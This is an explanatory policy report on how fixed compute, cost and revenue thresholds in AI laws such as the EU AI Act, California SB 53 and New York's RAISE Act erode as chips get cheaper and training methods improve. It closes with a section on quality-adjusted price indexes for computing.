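# How quickly dollar and compute thresholds in AI rules erode as training gets cheaper

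## Which thresholds AI rules use and what they count

Several AI laws use numerical thresholds to limit their rules to the largest models and the companies that build them. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's is ten times higher, at 10^26, and the state reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above these thresholds must, among other things, report serious safety incidents to the authorities.

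A threshold stays fixed after a legislature adopts it, while chips get faster, rented computing gets cheaper, and better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. The threshold's coverage (the set of models or developers that the rule applies to) therefore changes from year to year. To estimate how quickly it changes, we first need to know what each threshold measures and what its drafters wanted it to cover.

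### Training and its units

Each model these laws address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training finds good values for the parameters. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers begin with pretraining, a long run over a broad dataset that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on smaller, more specific datasets and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well.

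Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers usually store fractions. Some chips can also train with whole numbers, which is why American texts refer to "integer or floating-point operations". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because the chips don't run at top speed the whole time.

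Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Even specialists often confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines the FLOPs in these thresholds as operations "per second". Some rules also include a speed threshold. The 2023 US executive order set one for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

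Lawmakers have used three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a set number of training operations. A cost threshold is a set dollar cost for the computing used in training, such as $100 million. A revenue threshold is a set amount of annual revenue for the developer, such as $500 million, so it measures the company rather than any particular model.

### Why lawmakers count computing

Lawmakers worry about whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Nobody can test for these capabilities before the model exists, and some duties in these laws, such as guarding the model against theft, matter during training. Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will take much earlier, because they reserve chips and budget for it months ahead. The EU relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning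 that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before the run starts.

Compute is linked to danger only indirectly. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its error on held-out data. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if they are misused or fail. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it still compares well with other measures because it is easy to calculate, a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model, and a developer who cuts it to escape regulation will, with the same methods, get a weaker model.

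Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These figures assume a chip rental price they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high compute threshold therefore spares universities and small firms indirectly, while a cost threshold does so explicitly.

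Compute thresholds work worst for specialised models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the case of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Biology models typically need around a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold that covers them has to be far lower, and a great many laboratories may then exceed it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all.

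For these reasons they want the threshold to work as a first filter. When a model crosses it, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to test the model. The precautions required should then depend on the test results. The EU rule comes close to this design, since crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption. A provider can try to rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by citing precautions it has taken. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

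### The thresholds as of December 2026

| Rule | Date | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 30, 2023 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Entered into force August 1, 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties apply since August 2, 2025, and fines are possible since August 2, 2026 |
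| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed December 19, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | Replaced by the amended version |
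| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed March 27, 2026 | Follows California SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Follows California SB 53 | Enacted by August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | 2026 | Follows California SB 53 | Discussion draft |

The executive order's thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). Companies above them had to report to the government on their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

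SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both a compute test and a $100 million cost test. Under the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer was to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor dropped the cost test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report on each new model and give notice of critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, counting its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a full safety framework and assess their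 models for catastrophic risk. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, gives January 2026 as the start date for these duties.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law New York Governor Kathy Hochul first signed combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing cost, much as SB 1047 had. Hochul had made her signature conditional on amendments, which brought in California's definitions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main effect on scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, is that revenue now determines which developers carry the heavier duties, instead of computing. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

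The comparison of Illinois and the federal draft with California comes from *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

In the table, the $100 million cost threshold appears only in a bill that failed and in a text that New York has since replaced. The remaining rules use compute thresholds at two levels, one ten times the other, and the American laws also use revenue.

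### The purpose of 10^25 and 10^26

The two compute thresholds reflect different choices about how high to set them relative to the most advanced models of the time. Heim and Koessler classified the possible thresholds as of mid-2024. They placed the range from 10^25 to 10^26 operations at the frontier, alongside the strongest models then in existence, and the range from 10^26 to 10^27 above it.

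When President Biden signed the US executive order, no model on the market had crossed its threshold of 10^26 operations, roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The threshold was meant to give the government a view of the next generation of models before they arrived. A regulator who sets it that high in effect accepts that existing models do not need this kind of oversight. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, about a month after the order lapsed.

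The EU AI Act attaches its heavier duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The leading models of 2023 and 2024 already met its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU with an officially reported figure above 10^25, Inflection-2, and a few more that were above it by outside estimates, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

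California's legislators adopted the American compute threshold of 10^26 in SB 53. In the bill's findings, they describe a need to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They add that those companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks, which may call for further legislation. In a statement reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis, supporters described the companies above 10^26 as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. According to a California Assembly analysis, the sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped models below the compute threshold that an earlier draft had included. The $500 million figure is therefore at least partly a political compromise, and nobody derived it from a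 measurement of risk.

Policymakers set the compute thresholds at or just beyond the largest training runs they knew of, without claiming that danger begins there. The Center for Data Innovation, which favours a definition based on capabilities, sees "no strong technical basis" for any of these thresholds. That seems fair if it means that no experiment identified 10^25 or 10^26 as the point where danger begins.

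Which models count as "most advanced" or "at the frontier" changes with each new generation, but the figures of 10^25 and 10^26 stay fixed until someone with the authority to amend them does so. The drafters knew that the frontier would move. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change over time and does not tie it to a fixed level. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year so that the definition keeps applying to models "at the frontier", under a provision in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

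### What counts toward the total

To determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, a developer must decide which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for doing so. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training. The executive order covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not specify which stages of training counted.

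Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining compute. They pointed out that the scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and a new count each time would be a nuisance for everyone. But Heim and Koessler also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which counts against excluding it. Their percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, so the argument that fine-tuning is small is weaker to the extent that developers have since shifted compute to reinforcement learning.

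California's SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The text does not mention the computing used to produce synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written. It is also not entirely clear whether a company that lightly adapts someone else's very large model counts as a frontier developer. The definition depends on how much computing that person has used or intends to use, which on a natural reading excludes such a company.

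The European Commission has published the most detailed counting rules, in guidelines that do not bind the courts. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes every operation that contributes directly to updating the parameters, during or after pretraining. It also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. A developer who builds a model by merging existing ones must also count the computing used to train them.

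Providers may exclude safety tests and other evaluations, exploratory research that produces only knowledge for the staff, and failed experiments with synthetic data. They may also exclude auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. This last exclusion could be large, because the parent may account for most of the computing behind the small model's abilities. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, until the March 2026 amendments removed them.

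The Commission offers two ways of doing the sum. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U its utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 50 percent utilization. The result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model and works for most large language models of standard design:

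C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut their training text), and 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. Tripling both, to 600 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, would bring the total above 10^26.

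Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30 percent. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace 30 percent is a little over two months of growth. A rule that doubled the count would make training runs cross the threshold only six months earlier. Counting rules can therefore determine whether a model close to the threshold is covered, but they matter much less to how coverage changes over several years, with distillation as the likely exception.

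A model's total training compute can also keep rising after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining starts as part of one life cycle. A model released below 10^25 FLOP can therefore pass the threshold later through further training, so the provider has to keep tracking the total.

When a company modifies another company's model, the Commission regards it as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original figure is unknown and the company cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, for which the threshold in the guidelines is generally 10^23 FLOP. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk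 model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

California's SB 1047 had addressed the same problem with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the two approaches give nearly the same threshold. For one trained with 10^27, the European threshold rises to about 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 unless an agency changed it. The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. Its threshold for modified models therefore rises as models grow, while its 10^25 threshold stays fixed.

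## How falling costs change what a fixed threshold covers

Cheaper computing and better training methods both change what a fixed threshold covers, but they affect compute thresholds and cost thresholds differently. Simple algebra can separate the two causes.

### The formulas

Let F be a fixed compute threshold in FLOP and D a fixed cost threshold in dollars. Let p(t) be the price of one operation in year t, which depends on the chip's rental price, speed and utilization. Let A(t) be algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in a chosen base year. When A(t) reaches 3, a developer needs a third as many operations as in the base year for the same performance.

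If one operation costs p(t) dollars in year t, training a model with F operations costs F × p(t) dollars. A threshold of D dollars in computing costs therefore implies a compute threshold of D / p(t) operations in that year.

Effective compute lets us compare models trained in different years. It is training compute multiplied by A(t), which gives the number of operations a developer would have needed in the base year to get the same performance. A model at the compute threshold has an effective compute of F × A(t), and a model at the cost threshold has D × A(t) / p(t).

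Suppose that 10^18 FLOP cost $1 in the base year. (This is equivalent to renting an H100 for about $1.80 an hour, at the speed and utilization in the Commission's example.) A 10^26 FLOP run then costs $100 million, so the American compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold coincide. Suppose also that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Both rates are illustrative, and later sections cover the measured rates.

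| Quantity | Formula | Base year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run at the compute threshold | F × p(t) | $100 million | $22 million |
| Operations that $100 million buys | D / p(t) | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Effective compute at the compute threshold | F × A(t) | 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Effective compute at the cost threshold | D × A(t) / p(t) | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^29 |

Over five years, cheaper computing cuts the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 4.5 and better methods cut it by a factor of 243, a combined reduction of about 1,090-fold. A developer could then match the base-year 10^26 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the European threshold, for roughly $92,000.

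In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) used the trends of the time to project training costs at the US executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He estimated that a run of that size cost $155 million in 2024, and assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months. Hardware gains alone would cut the cost to $30 million by 2029. With algorithmic gains included, a developer could match the 2024 model for around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. Scharre rounds the combined five-year decline to a factor of 1,000, though his doubling times give about 740.

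Effective compute is only a stand-in for capability. A thousandfold increase doesn't make a model a thousand times as capable, and some abilities, such as three-digit addition, appear abruptly as training grows (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). F × A(t) can therefore rise smoothly for years while models just below a threshold suddenly gain a dangerous ability.

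The price p(t) does not appear in F × A(t), so cheaper chips do not change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do. Heim and Koessler make this point about Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which tells the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". They suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to adjust a compute threshold, but only because more developers can then afford to reach it.

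### How long a tenfold drift takes

If a quantity grows by a factor of g every year, it has grown by g^t after t years. Setting g^t equal to 10 and solving for t gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability at a fixed compute threshold drifts tenfold in 2.1 years. At sixfold it takes 1.3 years, and at sixtyfold 0.56 years, or less than seven months.

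The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years would match one trained with 10^26 in the base year. An unchanged European threshold would then correspond to the same level of capability as the American threshold did in the base year.

The three rates come from conflicting estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. It derives 16-fold to 60-fold from models of 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Because the formula uses logarithms, the drift time changes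 proportionally less than the rate does. Going from threefold to sixtyfold multiplies the annual gain by 20 but shortens the time a tenfold drift takes by a factor of less than four. That difference still matters to a legislature, because it determines whether a threshold drifts tenfold between two annual reviews or only over a two-year legislative session.

For a cost threshold, g is the product of both annual gains. At the illustrative rates, g is 1.35 × 3, or 4.05, so the tenfold drift takes 1.6 years instead of the 2.1 years for a compute threshold. A fixed cost threshold erodes faster than a fixed compute threshold as long as computing keeps getting cheaper.

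### Coverage in numbers, capability and money

People who say a threshold has become too low or too high may mean different things by coverage: how many models are above the threshold, how capable a model can be while staying below it, or which developers can afford to cross it. The formulas treat these separately.

A developer with a training budget of B dollars can cross a compute threshold of F operations when B / p(t) exceeds F, where p(t) is the price per operation at time t. The number of models above the threshold therefore rises when budgets grow or computing gets cheaper. Under a cost threshold, the number rises only when budgets grow, regardless of the price of computing.

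The upper limit for the strongest model below a compute threshold is F × A(t), which rises only as methods improve. Under a cost threshold, the limit also rises as computing gets cheaper.

A training run that just reaches the compute threshold costs F × p(t). In the worked example, this cost falls from $100 million to $22 million over five years, so companies with that much to spend can then reach the threshold. Under a cost threshold, the cost of reaching it stays constant by definition, apart from general inflation.

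Cheaper chips and better training methods have different effects on a fixed compute threshold. If chips stopped improving and every developer froze its budget while methods kept advancing, the number of covered models and the price of crossing the threshold would stay the same, but the effective compute of models below it would triple each year. If chips got cheaper while methods stood still, more and more developers would cross the threshold, but models below it would be no more capable than before.

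Heim and Koessler suggest that gains in algorithmic efficiency may also bring more of the less well-funded developers into a threshold's scope. The formulas support this only indirectly, since A(t) does not affect the cost of F operations. Efficiency gains would widen coverage if they made large runs more worthwhile, or if a regulator lowered the threshold in response. They can also reduce coverage, because a developer who wants a model of fixed quality needs fewer operations each year and may fall below the threshold.

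### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown model how the combined gain affects developers with different budgets. A developer invests an amount i. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations that investment buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how much performance those operations produce. Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time. The formulas above cover the simple case in which better methods multiply the effective size of every budget by the same factor.

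Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, which benefits leading developers as well.

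In one example, a large investor is the first to reach a "Capability X". A secondary company with a moderate budget reaches it after further improvements, and an individual or small research group reaches it last, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X. With the illustrative combined gain of 4.05 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.6 years behind, and one with a thousandth is about five years behind. The leader's advantage in effective compute does not narrow, because its budget is still ten or a thousand times larger.

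When a threshold is set at the frontier, a dangerous capability will tend to appear first in a model that the law covers, which gives regulators some warning before it spreads. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval a "critical period". But the threshold covers fewer and fewer of the later models with the same capability. If the leader needed ten times F to reach Capability X, other developers can reach it with F operations after ln 10 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If g is 3, that is again 2.1 years, and from then on models with Capability X can fall outside the law.

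The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers get the same improvements and that they use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the growth was among the large investors, widening their lead. Leading developers also keep their best methods private and in some cases design their own chips. A(t) therefore differs between developers. The strongest model below the threshold may come from a leader using private methods, while how soon other developers reach a given capability depends on the methods they can copy or rediscover. If a leader publishes a model's parameters, other developers get the capability immediately, without the training cost.

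The leading developers' advantage shrinks as performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and better methods have since mostly helped other developers catch up, because the leaders had little room left to improve.

The formulas also omit the compute a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more of it could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models trained above it, though the gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute. In that case, F × A(t) underestimates what people can do with an uncovered model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation and the reuse of existing models, which also reduce the training a developer must pay for.

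### Combining two tests

If a rule covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold F and a cost threshold D, its effective threshold in operations is the larger of F and D / p(t), where p(t) is the price per operation at time t. As computing gets cheaper, D / p(t) rises until it passes F, and after that the cost threshold alone determines which models are covered.

California's failed SB 1047, which would have covered only models above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, shows how soon the cost threshold can become the binding one. At Scharre's estimate of $155 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, the compute threshold would have been binding in 2024. At his rate of hardware improvement, the cost of that run would have dropped below $100 million about sixteen months later, making the cost threshold binding. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million implies that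 the cost threshold was binding from the outset, at roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends adding such a cost test to keep a law from reaching ever smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. The test does this, but once the cost threshold is binding, the effective compute of uncovered models grows by a factor of 4.05 a year in the worked example instead of 3.

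An "or" test covers a model that exceeds either threshold, so the effective threshold, measured in operations, is the smaller of F and D / p(t). Once computing is cheap enough, only the compute threshold matters. Cheaper hardware then no longer loosens the rule, but better methods still do, because F × A(t) keeps growing.

An "or" test helps more when the alternative isn't a compute or dollar amount. Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. The criteria include the number of users and the model's abilities. The US executive order's "or" test was more limited because its alternative, a threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models, was also fixed.

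A rule can also require revenue in addition to other attributes, in which case a developer that lacks any one of them is exempt. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains enormous models but sells nothing never becomes a "large frontier developer". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, partly addresses this. Its basic duties depend only on compute, with a threshold of 10^26. The next tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and the top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, credits the spending test with catching developers that have modest revenue and huge costs. But the bill requires both amounts, so the middle tier covers such developers only because its revenue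 threshold is low. A developer with no revenue is still exempt from the heavier duties, however much it spends.

### Constant capability or a constant number of models

To keep a compute threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator has to lower it every year, to F / A(t). Keeping the number of covered models constant instead requires raising it as fast as training runs grow.

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26, training efficiency triples each year, and every developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report. After two years, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering models of the same capability, but rise to 1.6 × 10^27, 144 times higher, to keep covering the same number of models. Keeping the cost of crossing it constant would require a threshold of about 1.8 × 10^26. If the threshold stays at 10^26, it covers a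 growing number of models while also missing a growing number that are as capable as those it was written to catch.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge the dilemma but don't think regulators must keep lowering a threshold as a given capability takes less compute to reach. Better defences, or fewer people trying to misuse models, can make that capability less dangerous, so they treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Experience might also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Scharre likewise thinks the direction of any change should depend on what regulators learn about 10^26 FLOP models, and he sees a case for leaving the threshold unchanged. If frontier models reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s, he expects that better methods will take about five more years to bring the same performance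 down to 10^26. A 10^26 threshold would then cover the later models that match that performance, even though it looked too low when the frontier was at 10^28.

The EU AI Act contains both goals. It defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read these as a moving group, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. But the Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and these are a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities.

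Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the official in charge may only increase the thresholds. The official must target the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. If 10^26 FLOP models proved dangerous and better methods let developers reproduce them with 10^25 FLOP, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover the new models. *Congress moves at tech pace* asks the sponsors to reverse the provision so that the compute threshold can go down instead of up. The rule could then keep covering models of the same capability as training became more efficient, but it would cover a growing number of developers, and the official could not raise the threshold to exclude any of them.

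## How price indexes measure the cost of computing

The formulas above treat p(t), the price of one operation, as a known number, but it is hard to measure because the product keeps changing. A developer who rented chips in 2020 and again in 2026 rented different machines, and part of any price difference reflects the improvement. Economists have had this problem with computers since the 1950s. Their standard tool is a quality-adjusted price index, which removes the part of a price change that comes from the product getting better or worse.

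### Matched models and hedonic regressions

A matched-model index includes only products on sale in both periods being compared and averages their price changes. A new chip therefore doesn't affect the index until its second period on the market, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

A hedonic index instead estimates what quality is worth, by fitting a regression of price on the product's characteristics. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, fit this equation to each pair of adjacent years:

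ln P(i,t) = α + Σ β(k) × X(k,i,t) + δ × D(t) + ε(i,t)

P(i,t) is the price of chip i in year t, and X(k,i,t) is the chip's value for characteristic k, such as the logarithm of its speed. The coefficient β(k) measures how much the price rises with that characteristic. D(t) is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, α is a constant, and ε(i,t) is the part of the price the equation doesn't explain. The price change at constant quality is e^δ − 1, apart from a small statistical correction.

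An invented example with two chip generations shows how far the methods can disagree.

| Chip | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, small | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Old, large | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| New, small | 2 | Not on sale | $5,000 |
| New, large | 4 | Not on sale | $10,000 |

The matched-model index shows no change, because neither old chip changed price. A hedonic regression on newly released chips alone (the old pair in year 1, the new pair in year 2) shows a 50 percent fall. A regression on all six prices shows a fall of only 19 percent, because the old chips, now poor value, reduce the estimated decline. The 50 percent figure is right for a buyer who always takes the newest chip, but too large for the whole market if many customers still buy the old ones.

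### Weights

An index should give little weight to a price cut on a chip that hardly anyone buys. Suppose that in year 3 the large old chip still costs $10,000 while the large new one drops to $6,000. Customers bought 80 old and 20 new chips in year 2, and 10 old and 90 new ones in year 3. (The small chips can be ignored here.)

A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the earlier year's purchases in both years. Those purchases cost $1,000,000 in year 2 and would cost $920,000 in year 3, a fall of 8 percent. A Paasche index uses the later year's purchases, which would have cost $1,000,000 in year 2 and cost $640,000 in year 3, a fall of 36 percent. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.92 × 0.64), or about 0.77, a fall of 23 percent. To keep the weights current, statisticians usually chain the index by calculating a link for each pair of adjacent years and multiplying the links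 together.

Careful weighting can't correct for a quality change that the index leaves out. The matched-model link from year 1 to year 2 showed no price change, so the chained Fisher index fell by 23 percent over the two years, while the price of one unit of speed in the newest large chip fell from $5,000 to $1,500, or 70 percent.

Researchers seldom know the quantities sold. Coyle (2019), in *Statistics for the Digital Age*, counted 144 products at Amazon's cloud business in August 2018 and found no weights for combining their prices.

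### Microprocessors and the official US index

Until the early 2000s, Intel cut the posted price of nearly every chip as it aged, so a matched-model index captured the decline. Intel then largely stopped making these cuts. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters, compared with about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. They couldn't tell whether Intel had changed its pricing or was giving large customers discounts that it did not post. Either way, a matched-model index barely moves when posted prices stay flat, even if each new chip is much better value than the last.

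The table gives their average annual price changes. "Early prices" are those from a chip's first four quarters on sale, and the test scores come from SPEC, a non-profit that times processors on standard tasks.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
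| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The official index must have been badly off by the end of the period, because posted prices for newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year throughout, even before quality adjustment. The choice of quality measure mattered almost as much as the choice of method. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, stopped rising around 2004 because of heat, and Intel improved its chips in other ways. A regression on clock speed and other technical characteristics therefore missed much of the gain users got.

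The 42 percent figure still doesn't measure how fast an operation got cheaper, because the hedonic index values extra speed at a premium. In the later regressions the coefficient on performance was mostly around 2.6, which means that a chip with twice the performance sold for about six times the price. A developer who spreads a training run over thousands of chips can often use two slower chips in place of one fast one, so simple price per unit of performance is closer to p(t). After 2004, test performance rose by about 29 percent a year and posted prices fell by 11 percent, which implies that price per unit of performance fell by roughly 31 percent a year.

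Sawyer and So proposed hedonic adjustment in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* after noting the same shift in pricing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses a hedonic model with a performance benchmark for desktop processors and plans to re-estimate it every quarter. The underlying problem remains because microprocessor prices still change mostly when one product replaces another, according to Adams and Sawyer (2024) in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*.

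### The long-run cost of a computation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, divided cost by performance directly instead of using hedonic regressions. He measured performance by linking addition speed for early calculators to test suites for modern computers, and he estimated what each machine cost to own and run. By this measure, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. The decline averaged 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47 percent a year after that. These percentages are converted from his logarithmic rates.

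The official price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 16 percent a year after inflation from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's measure fell by 44 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. Nordhaus says they differ because the official index adjusted for components instead of measuring performance, and because a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and the other parts were probably getting cheaper more slowly than the processor.

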